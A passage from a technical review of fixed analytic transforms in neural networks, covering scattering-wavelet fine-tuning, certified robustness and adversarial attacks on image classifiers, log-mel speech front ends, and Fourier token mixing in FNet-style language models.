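None of these networks is close to the best available. A linear classifier on frozen features from *DINOv3* (2025), a vision model pretrained on a huge image collection, reaches 87.2% on DTD, and *HiPerViT* (2026) reaches 93.05%. In *Task Matrices* (2025), a smaller DINOv3 model reaches 98.8% on EuroSAT after fine-tuning. Pretrained networks also need fewer labelled images. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.2% on EuroSAT with 500 images, about the same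 accuracy as the fine-tuned scattering network reached with some 17,000. The approach of Zhang and colleagues therefore makes most sense where no suitable pretrained network exists, or where the meaning of the weights matters more than accuracy.

### The price of the penalty

With all the training data, the strong penalty lowered scores by 2.5 points on DTD and EuroSAT, 7 on MINC-2500 and 1 on SuroTex. With less data, a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1 sometimes did slightly better than none, but never by more than the variation between runs.

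As the theory predicts, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on every collection except EuroSAT. On the full MINC-2500, it cut the gap from 20 points to 3, but only because training accuracy fell from about 77% to 53%. Test accuracy fell too, so the smaller gap didn't mean that the network did better on new images.

The large loss on MINC-2500 fits earlier results with pretrained networks. Anchoring weights to their starting values helps only if good weights lie near those values, and *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that anchoring to pretrained values works worse than ordinary weight decay when the new images differ greatly from the old ones.

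Even with λ = 0, the filters can't change freely, because Zhang and colleagues trained them with a very small step size, 0.0001, after fitting the classifier separately. This may explain why training every pixel improved their results with few images but worsened those of Gauthier and colleagues, who used step sizes of up to 0.06 for their linear models. The two groups also used different images and architectures, and Zhang and colleagues didn't include the four-number method in their comparison.

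### Measuring how much of a wavelet remains

A wavelet has zero mean, so Zhang and colleagues first measured each trained filter's zero-frequency component, its response to a uniform image. In the example above, this corresponds to the sum of the two weights: 0 for [1, −1], 0.08 for [1.05, −0.97] and 1.1 for [0.9, 0.2].

Among the filters that started from random numbers, the typical one failed this test about as badly as the worst. In the fine-tuned networks, the median filter stayed much closer to zero, and a stronger penalty brought it closer still. As the training set grew, the network became more accurate, but its least wavelet-like filter drifted further from zero and became harder to interpret, though the penalty limited the drift.

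A filter can pass this test without being a wavelet. PCANet's filters, for example, also sum to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched, for each trained filter f, for the Morlet wavelet m that matches it best, and calculated

ρ = ‖f − m‖ / ‖f‖

The search covers the same four numbers that Gauthier and colleagues train, so a filter from their method has ρ = 0 by design. A value of 0.3 means the squared difference between the filter and its nearest Morlet wavelet is 9% of the filter's energy.

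Filters that moved less stayed closer to Morlet wavelets. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned and randomly started filters that had moved equally far, and found the fine-tuned ones much closer to Morlet wavelets. They conclude that the resemblance isn't merely a result of moving less. The comparison supports this less than it appears to, because the random filters began far from any Morlet wavelet and would have needed to move towards one to resemble it.

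A scattering transform also needs its wavelets spread over different scales and directions. To check whether training preserved this spread, Zhang and colleagues matched each trained filter to one in the original set and compared direction, frequency and width. These hardly changed with the penalty (λ = 1), but without it (λ = 0) they changed substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT. However, when trained on the full data, the networks without the penalty were the most accurate.

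### Whether close weights mean close behaviour

The argument for anchored fine-tuning assumes that a network with nearly the same weights does nearly the same thing. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tested this assumption on ordinary networks in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*. They saved copies of a network as it trained on CIFAR-10, then compared how far its weights moved with how much its outputs changed.

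As the weights moved away from their starting point, the outputs did too, but the same amount of weight movement changed the outputs by different amounts during training, with the largest changes early on. From one pass through the data to the next, larger weight movements mostly went with smaller output changes. Three networks with different random starts had very different weights, but their outputs changed in nearly the same way at first.

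Some evidence suggests that a penalty on weights can restrain behaviour. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) tracked a pretrained model as it adapted to EuroSAT with Li and colleagues' weight penalty. The model's features first moved away from the original model's, then moved back towards them.

Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on this point. They measured how much images of one class vary relative to the distance between classes, using only the directions that affect the classifier's output. On the full SuroTex, this ratio was 0.12 for fixed scattering, 0.13 after fine-tuning with λ = 1 and 0.15 with λ = 0, so the penalty kept behaviour closer to the start. On DTD, the ratio fell from 3.16 to 2.50 without the penalty and to 2.32 with it. By this measure, the network whose weights were more tightly anchored moved further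 from its original behaviour on DTD.

Channel mixing makes it riskier to infer behaviour from weights. Suppose one output begins as a single wavelet of size 1 acting on one channel, and training adds filters of size 0.1 on 26 neighbouring channels. The weights have moved by only √(26 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.5, and the original wavelet is unchanged. But if the neighbouring channels carry similar signals, the small contributions add up to 2.6 times the original one. The output's old caption would then describe the smaller part of what it measures. This can happen even when every filter has a low ρ, because ρ measures each filter separately.

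The case that the network is built from known components is therefore stronger before fine-tuning than after it. Neither group traces an individual classification back to the wavelets that produced it.

A direct test would replace every trained filter with its nearest Morlet wavelet, set the mixing weights back to zero and measure accuracy again. Lindeberg and colleagues ran a similar test on ConvNeXt, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. If accuracy barely changed, the wavelet description would account for most of what the network does. If it fell to the level of fixed scattering, the improvement from training would come from the parts the description leaves out.

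## What the guarantees prove about robustness

Keeping a network's weights near known values guarantees little about what the network does, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits how much its output can change for a given change in input. The scattering transform never increases the distance between two images, so a linear classifier on its coefficients has a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the classification. The radius is useful only if it is large enough and still holds when learned layers follow the transform, as they usually do.

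### From non-expansion to a certified radius

A linear classifier gives class k the score wₖ·Sx + bₖ, where Sx is the list of scattering coefficients, wₖ the weights for that class and bₖ a constant. Suppose class y has the highest score. Its margin over another class j is

mⱼ(x) = (w_y − wⱼ)·Sx + b_y − bⱼ

Now an attacker adds a change δ to the pixels. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the transform does not increase distances, so

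|mⱼ(x + δ) − mⱼ(x)| ≤ ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ‖S(x + δ) − Sx‖ ≤ ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ‖δ‖

Class j cannot overtake class y while the right-hand side is smaller than the original margin. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights, for whichever class makes this smallest:

r(x) = minimum over j of mⱼ(x) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖

Suppose a picture has only two coefficients, (2, 1), and the three classes have weights (3, 0) for cat, (2, 0) for dog and (−1, 3) for truck. The scores are then 6, 4 and 1. Dog is 2 points behind cat, and their weights differ by (1, 0), which has length 1, so no change smaller than 2/1 = 2 can turn the answer into dog. Truck is 5 points behind cat, but their weights differ by (4, −3), which has length 5, so the guarantee against truck extends only to a distance of 5/5 = 1. The certified radius is the smaller of these distances,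 1, and is set by truck even though truck has the lowest score.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can change one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, the same distance changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level, too little to see. Changing every value by one grey level gives a distance of 1.5, which is outside the guarantee.

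Any rescaling of the coefficients counts as part of the weights. Researchers often divide each scattering channel by its standard deviation before classifying, as Oyallon and colleagues did in their ImageNet hybrid. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.01, dividing by it multiplies the channel's effective weight by 100 and can shrink the radius accordingly.

The radius also guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such guarantees, that a confidently wrong network stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

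### How learned layers weaken the bound

When a learned network follows the transform, the same argument needs the Lipschitz constant L of the whole system. Brau and colleagues give the radius as

r(x) = m(x) / (√2 × L)

where m is the gap between the two highest scores. The factor √2 allows for the top score falling while another rises.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound on L, as with the zebra network in the first section. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a gap of 5, the radius is then 5 / (1.414 × 1,024) ≈ 0.0035. Ordinary digital pictures store colour values in steps of 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, so even the smallest edit falls outside the radius, and the guarantee, though true, covers only the original picture.

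Replacing the first two layers with a scattering transform reduces their factor in the bound from 4 to 1. The bound falls to 256 and the radius rises to 0.014, enough to cover a change of three grey levels in one colour value of one pixel. The guarantee is still useless because the remaining eight layers are unconstrained.

Multiplying the constants can also greatly exaggerate a network's sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, but together they return the original numbers. If ten layers alternate this way, multiplying their constants gives a bound of 1,024, although the network's true constant is 1.

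Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to calculate tighter bounds. Their method tracks how much energy each layer outputs and how much it passes on, so that it doesn't count the same energy twice. For scattering networks, which output coefficients at every order, it gives the best possible constant, 1. For the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another learned network, the calculated bounds were still about a thousand times larger than numerical estimates of the largest local stretching. Typical changes between ImageNet pictures produced another thousand times less variation than those estimates. (These figures compare squared distances.)

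But the danger is real, not just an artefact of loose bounds. Brau and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 picture that an ordinary ResNet-56 classified with a comfortable margin of 10.2. Moving the picture by about 0.07 in the right direction reduced this margin to zero.

### Deformations and pixel noise

*Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) states the scattering transform's stability to deformations as a separate result from non-expansion.

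For example, a 224 × 224 greyscale picture might have vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, so the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 224. Non-expansion alone allows the coefficients to change by up to 224. The translation theorem also applies, because the picture has only moved, and it gives a much tighter limit when the averaging window is wide.

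An attacker's noise is usually not a deformation. A deformation only moves existing colours around, so it can't add a faint speckle to a picture of a plain blue sky. If an attacker adds one, the deformation theorem doesn't apply, and the only remaining guarantee is non-expansion. This prevents the transform from amplifying the speckle, but a classifier with large weights can still amplify it.

### Attacks on scattering classifiers

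Oyallon and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They calculated how each pixel affected the score of a chosen wrong class, moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raised that score, and looked for the smallest step that changed the answer. In their published example, a linear classifier on scattering coefficients labeled an altered picture of a tiger cat as a magnetic compass. They concluded that with a linear classifier, being "only 1-Lipschitz is not sufficient", and suggested a nonlinear classifier designed to withstand known kinds of noise. The example proves that such attacks exist, but they give no success rate, and the classifier was right on only 17.4% of unaltered pictures.

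Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, measured the accuracy of a small hybrid under attack on CIFAR-10. They placed two learned convolutional layers and a linear classifier after the transform and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 grey levels, a standard limit for this dataset. Their main attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in 20 small steps to raise the network's error while keeping each value within that limit. It reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 0.04%.

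Non-expansion therefore gave this hybrid no practical protection, much as the Saab network's finite bound had given it little on MNIST.

### A noisy model of the visual cortex

One fixed front end did seem to make ImageNet networks much harder to fool. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) began by comparing 30 networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques, the first area of the cortex to process images. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also kept more of their accuracy under weak attacks (r = 0.85).

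They then modelled this area directly and put the model in front of learned networks, calling the result VOneNet. It has 512 fixed Gabor filters, which are similar to Morlet wavelets. The team took the filters' directions, frequencies and sizes from measurements of real neurons. Half of the channels pass through a rectifier, and the other half combine two copies of a filter a quarter of a cycle apart, which removes the phase as the scattering modulus does. The model then adds random noise to every response, with more for stronger responses, because real neurons respond irregularly. The result passes through a learned 1×1 convolution and then the rest of an ordinary network.

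Noise can make a network look robust by making the gradients that an attack uses unreliable. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of the attack and checked that stronger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero. But the attacks behind their main result were very weak. The ones that capped the change to each colour value set the cap at either a quarter of a grey level or one grey level.

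*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested the same front end on ImageNet with a different attack and changes of up to about two grey levels, while Su and Kempe tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight. The table also includes adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered.

| Test | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
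|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, weak attacks | ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| | VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| | VOneNet without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |
| | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| ImageNet, stronger attacks | Wide ResNet-18 | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| | VOneNet | 68.7% | 11.9% |
| | Wide ResNet-18, adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard attacks | VOneNet | 58.7% | 9.5% |
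| | VOneNet without noise | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| | Scattering hybrid without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| | Scattering hybrid with noise | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| | Small network, adversarial training | 58.1% | 26.2% |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under the weak attacks and was over nine points more accurate on clean images. Under the stronger attacks on ImageNet, its accuracy fell to 11.9%, compared with 43.5% for adversarial training and 0.1% for the ordinary network. The front end does improve robustness, but far less than the first results suggested.

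Most of the protection comes from the noise. Removing it lowered VOneNet's accuracy under the weak attacks by 30.6 points, leaving it only about four points above ResNet-50. But noise alone is not enough. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, it improved less than half as much as VOneNet overall on attacked and naturally degraded pictures. When they kept the noise during training but switched it off during the attack, VOneNet retained over half of its gain. The noise therefore both made the attack harder and led the learned layers to find more robust features.

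The ablation weakens the original biological argument. As Dapello and colleagues acknowledge, VOneNet predicts the neurons about equally well with and without noise, yet its robustness differs greatly. Some later work, including *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), has dropped the noise.

### Adding noise to the scattering coefficients

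Su and Kempe asked whether plain wavelets could replace the model of the cortex. They added Gaussian noise of constant strength to the scattering coefficients, and accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to 24.8%, compared with 9.5% for VOneNet.

They used three attacks, and each figure above for CIFAR-10 is the lowest of the three results. This matters because an attack can only set an upper limit on a network's robustness. AutoAttack, a collection of attacks designed as a demanding test, left the noisy scattering network with 39.9% accuracy, while projected gradient descent left it with 24.8%. AutoAttack evidently missed many of the changes that fool this network. Su and Kempe treat the AutoAttack results as evidence of genuine robustness, and by that measure their network clearly beats adversarial training. By the lowest figures, it is slightly less robust than adversarial training,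 and it is also 12 points less accurate on clean images.

The comparison with VOneNet is also imperfect because the same noise affected it and the scattering network very differently. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 lowered VOneNet's clean accuracy by about one point, but lowered the scattering network's from 76.4% to 36.0%. The noise was probably much larger relative to the scattering coefficients, which are averages and therefore tend to be small. This stronger disturbance may explain part of the wavelets' apparent advantage.

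None of these results is a guarantee, since a better attack could lower any of them.

### What learned networks can certify

Learned networks can now have guarantees if their designers constrain them during training. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading approaches for changes measured by the distance used here.

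A Lipschitz network keeps the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1, so the product of these constants stays at 1 however deep the network is. The usual tool is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Training must also reward large margins, because a network can satisfy this constraint and still have tiny ones. One loss function does this by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that score has to exceed the others by at least that much.

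The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to the stated radius.

| LipNeXt model | Accuracy on clean images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| The same model | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
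| ImageNet, 2 billion weights | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model was also trained on pictures generated by a diffusion model, but its certified radii are still small. A distance of 0.14 corresponds to a change of 36 grey levels in a single colour value, or about two thirds of a grey level in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture. Su and Kempe's attacks can change a picture by a distance of up to 1.74.

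Making robustness provable greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt, with 2 billion weights, is about as accurate on clean images as AlexNet was in 2012. The most accurate modern networks can't simply adopt the method, because the attention layers in vision transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

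Randomized smoothing avoids the constraint on the layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the next, the radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.32. The formula holds for any classifier, however irregular, because averaging over the noise smooths its output.

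Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so *Training on Foveated Images* estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, at a confidence of at least 99.9%. That number of copies limits the radius to about four times σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this limit on MNIST, where a pretrained smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had 90.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 and none at a radius of 1. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

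A diffusion model can remove much of the noise before classification, so smoothing can use powerful pretrained classifiers without changing them. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% top-1 accuracy. Lipschitz networks can't use pretrained classifiers unchanged, but their radius is proved exactly, and they need to process each picture only once.

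Formal verifiers try to prove that no input change within a given distance alters a trained network's answer. They write the network as a system of constraints and pass it to a solver. A rectifier behaves differently for positive and negative inputs, so each one whose input could change sign doubles the number of cases, and thirty give about a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many cases early, but the problem is NP-complete, and Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Faster verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one, so they sometimes fail to prove a guarantee that is true.

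The software that issues a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one well-known certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common procedure for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and therefore overestimates the radius.

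### Whether an analytic front end helps

No published study appears to have certified a network with a scattering front end or compared one with a similar network that learns its first layers. The case for such a front end therefore rests on theory.

The main advantage of the scattering transform is that the Lipschitz constant of its wavelet layers follows from their formula, so nobody has to estimate it or enforce it during training. If the layers after them also had a constant of 1, so would the complete network. Smoothing would also work on the scattering coefficients. If a network adds Gaussian noise to them and takes a majority vote, the smoothing formula gives a radius in terms of the coefficients, and the same radius holds for the pixels because the transform doesn't increase distances. With a noise level of 0.15 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.19, provided that the pixel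 values enter the transform without rescaling. Su and Kempe had everything needed for this calculation but only ran attacks. A more careful calculation might give a larger radius, since the transform discards most positions after averaging and may shrink distances further.

However, the averaging that makes the transform tolerant of shifts may also weaken guarantees against noise, because it can shrink the distances between pictures of different classes. Suppose a picture of a cat and one of a dog are 10 apart in pixels but only 4 apart in scattering coefficients. If a certificate relies only on distances between coefficients and a constant of 1, the radii for the two pictures can't add up to more than 4, because the protected regions would otherwise overlap. Without the transform, the radii could add up to 10.

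Formal verifiers would probably gain little. Many of them are built for rectifiers, but the modulus contains a square root. A verifier could skip the transform and start from all coefficients within the permitted distance, but it would then have to rule out failures that no picture could cause. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the usual transform turns 3,072 numbers into 15,552, and most combinations of these don't correspond to any picture.

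A much simpler analytic component, the one-pixel shift, has already proved useful. Hu and colleagues showed that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the channel and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned spatial filters. Each block mixes the channels with a learned orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one pixel left, right, up or down, and mixes them again with further orthogonal matrices. The nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some channels. The theorem does not apply to a bank of wavelets, because the bank turns one channel into many and can preserve distances as a whole even though no single wavelet does.

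The fixed shifts don't seem to reduce accuracy. Trained on CIFAR-10 without added artificial images, a LipNeXt with 64 million weights had 71.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 and 45.9% at 0.42. BRONet, a network with learned convolutions and 68 million weights, had 70.6% and 42.5%. Other parts of the two designs also differ, so the shifts may not be responsible for the small lead. The shifts also make training faster. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data, while a BRONet with 86 million took 10.5.

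LipNeXt has both a known spatial operation at every depth and a useful guarantee for the whole network, which none of the wavelet hybrids has achieved. It still doesn't explain individual answers, and its shifts act on learned mixtures of channels.

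## Fixed transforms in speech and language models

Fixed filters suit images because an object can move, bend or change size and still be the same object. Speech has a similar geometry, since a sentence spoken slightly later or more slowly contains the same words. Text mostly lacks this geometry, and fixed transforms have worked much less well on it.

### The log-mel spectrogram

A microphone records sound as a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech. Many speech recognizers turn this list into a log-mel spectrogram before any learned layer processes it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio.

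The calculation cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows of 400 numbers each, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. It fades out the ends of each window, takes a Fourier transform and squares the magnitudes. This gives the energy at each frequency and discards the phase. Triangular filters then add up the energy in 80 frequency bands.

The bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception. Camargo (2026), in *MelT*, gives a standard formula for a frequency of f hertz:

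μ(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, but the one from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz covers only 15, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Finally, the calculation takes the logarithm of each band's energy, so doubling the energy raises the band's value by the same amount for a quiet sound as for a loud one. A 30-second recording becomes a grid of 3,000 time steps by 80 bands.

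The spectrogram's wide bands at high frequencies give it some of the scattering transform's tolerance to stretching. In *LEAF*, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) credit Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat with proving this tolerance decades after engineers designed the filters to imitate the ear.

However, the logarithm makes any Lipschitz bound very weak. Programs compute log(S + ε), where S is the energy in a band and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If S is the square of an amplitude, this step can stretch small differences in amplitude by a factor of up to 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, that maximum is 100,000 and occurs in near silence.

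Whisper passes the spectrogram through two small learned convolutions and then a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The largest version has 1.55 billion learned weights, while the spectrogram has none. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper often output plausible but wrong names for speakers. The spectrogram can't explain these errors, because the sound rarely reveals a speaker's name. They attributed the errors to training transcripts that included speakers' names, and removed the behaviour by briefly training on transcripts without them.

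### Front ends that learn from audio

Zeghidour and colleagues note that researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments behind it. Their alternative, LEAF, keeps the same sequence of operations but learns the settings. Its 40 filters resemble Morlet wavelets, and training adjusts the frequency and width of each. LEAF also replaces the logarithm with a learned compression, which divides each band's energy by its own recent average and then takes a root. This makes sudden sounds stand out against steady ones, such as a hum.

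LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy over eight classification tasks, compared with 73.9% for the log-mel spectrogram. Most of the gain came from the learned compression. Mel filters with a learned compression reached 76.4%, while LEAF's learned filters with an ordinary logarithm reached 74.6%. The learned filters also stayed close to the mel scale.

*EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) repeated the comparison with a better training schedule. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks in both papers. The papers split the data differently, so the fairest comparisons are between results from the same paper.

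| Task | Mel, 2021 | LEAF, 2021 | Mel, 2022 | LEAF, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 92.4% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Language spoken | 76.5% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| Emotion in speech | 49.1% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Musical instrument | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| Musical pitch | 91.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

LEAF kept a clear lead over fixed mel filters only in identifying languages, and the fixed filters did better on that task's validation data. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner concluded that neither LEAF nor their faster version consistently beats fixed mel filters. The fixed front end also processed about 85,000 one-second clips per second, compared with 250 for LEAF.

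In *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) trained a speech recognition front end on 311 hours of telephone calls, starting from random filters. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 12.4%, compared with 11.5% for the log-mel spectrogram. The learned front end fitted the training data better but did worse on new recordings, a sign of overfitting.

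The usual remedy is to hide a group of neighbouring channels during training. This works with a spectrogram because neighbouring channels contain neighbouring frequencies, but learned channels come in no particular order. Vieting and colleagues therefore hid frequencies in a Fourier transform of the recording and converted the result back to sound before passing it to the learned filters. The learned front end needed this fixed transform during training, together with random changes of tempo, to lower its error rate to 11.3%, level with the best log-mel results of 11.2% and 11.3%.

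### What leading speech recognizers use

The mel front end has kept the same basic design for four decades, according to Camargo, and it remains common in strong systems. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recognizer from Alibaba that starts from 128 filterbank channels. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) specifies that these are log-mel features with the same window length and spacing as Whisper's. Alibaba's general-purpose model for text, images and sound also starts from filterbank features, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

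*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking that covered 86 speech recognition systems in March 2026. The best had a word error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings, and the larger Qwen3-ASR model had 5.76%. About a third of the open models derive from Whisper.

The main exception is Meta's recognizer for more than 1,600 languages (*Omnilingual ASR*, 2025). It processes raw audio with learned convolutions and has an encoder with seven billion weights, pretrained on 4.3 million hours of speech. It ranked 53rd in English, with an error rate of 8.14%. But across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, its error rate averaged 4.39%, better than Qwen3-ASR's 5.11% and Whisper large-v3's 4.81%. These results show that a learned front end can work well with enough training speech, but they don't isolate its effect, because the systems also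 differ in their data, size and languages.

A designer can also change the transform's formula after training. Camargo measured energy directly at the mel frequencies instead of adding up Fourier energies in bands. Error rates stayed statistically equivalent for Whisper models of medium size and above without retraining, and the new calculation ran 1.6 to 3.3 times faster.

### FNet: a Fourier transform in place of attention

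A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In a transformer, attention passes information between tokens. It compares every token with every other, and the results determine how much each one contributes to the others' new representations.

Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, removed attention from BERT, a model that analyses whole passages but doesn't write text. They replaced it with

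y = Re(F_seq(F_hidden(x)))

F_hidden is a Fourier transform of each token's list of numbers, F_seq is a Fourier transform along the sequence of tokens, and Re keeps the real part. The learned layers that follow process each position separately.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, each represented by a single number: 1, 2, 0 and 1. FNet computes

first output: 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4
second output: 1 − 0 = 1
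third output: 1 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −2
fourth output: 1 − 0 = 1

The second output is the first token minus the third, whatever the words are. Attention could give the second token more weight in one sentence and none in another.

Lee-Thorp and colleagues compared several ways of mixing tokens on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In one test, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive.

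| Mixing method | GLUE average | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (BERT-Base) | 83.3 | 84 | 93 |
| Learned matrices, the same for every text | 77.0 | 74 | 94 |
| Fourier transform (FNet-Base) | 76.7 | 72 | 95 |
| Fourier transform, with attention in the last two layers | 80.6 | 78 | 94 |
| Random matrices | 56.6 | 51 | 76 |
| None | 49.3 | 34 | 48 |

FNet-Base reaches 92% of BERT's average score, and the larger version reaches 97% (81.9 against 84.7). These percentages overstate how well FNet replaces attention, because a model that cannot mix tokens still averages 49.3. Relative to that baseline, FNet-Base achieves about four fifths of the gain that attention provides.

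Learned matrices score only 0.3 points higher than the Fourier transform, so little of the gap to BERT comes from using a formula. Most of it comes from mixing every text with the same weights.

FNet is faster than an ordinary transformer because attention on N tokens requires about N² comparisons, while a fast Fourier transform takes about N log N operations. With 512 tokens, FNet-Base trained 80% faster than BERT on graphics processors. In a separate test with 4,096 tokens, FNet processed a batch in 43 milliseconds, compared with 244 for an ordinary transformer.

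### Why attention survived

FNet was less accurate than BERT, and it could not generate text. A text generator learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, so training must hide the later ones. Attention computes its weights before using them, so a program can set the weights for later tokens to zero. *Caracal* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fast Fourier transform does not allow this because it never computes its weights explicitly. Running a separate transform on the text up to each token would take longer than attention.

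*CNet* (2026) removes this obstacle with a fast method for a Fourier transform in which each output uses only the current and earlier tokens. Its weights are still the same for every text.

Other successors learn part of the mixing. In *The FFT Strikes Again*, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and colleagues (2025) apply a learned gate to the frequencies before transforming back. They report that their model matches or exceeds attention on a collection of books and on ImageNet, and runs up to seven times faster than an optimized version of attention.

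Gan and colleagues compute the output at token t as

r(t) = v(t)g(0) + v(t−1)g(1) + … + v(0)g(t)

where learned layers compute both v and g from the text. The Fourier transform only makes this sum faster, and a direct calculation would give the same result. The transform is still a known operation, but it no longer determines how tokens mix.

Gan and colleagues' largest model has 724 million weights and averaged 49.0% on eight language tasks, compared with 48.7% for a transformer with 757 million. At extracting facts from web pages, it scored 8.8% against the transformer's 16.4%. A third of its layers also use attention over a window of 256 tokens, and without them its average fell to 48.2%. They suggest that attention is better at retrieval because it matches individual tokens directly.

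### The geometry that text lacks

The scattering transform's stability theorem is about small deformations. An image can be deformed slightly because it samples a continuous scene, so a program can estimate the values between pixels. Text has no intermediate values between words. The smallest possible edit to a sentence inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. Reordering the same words can change the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A sentence also has no equivalent of rotating an image.

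Speech can be deformed slightly without changing the words. Vieting and colleagues changed the tempo of their recordings by up to 30%. The transcripts remained correct, and the altered recordings improved training.

Text keeps one of these symmetries, since a phrase usually means the same thing if it starts one token later. Salama, Youssef and Diab (2026) replaced attention with wavelets in *WNet* and found that the standard wavelet transform breaks this symmetry. It keeps only every second value, so its output depends on whether a phrase starts at an odd or an even position. For the simplest wavelet, moving random inputs by one token changed the output by 110% of its size. They avoided the problem by keeping every value.

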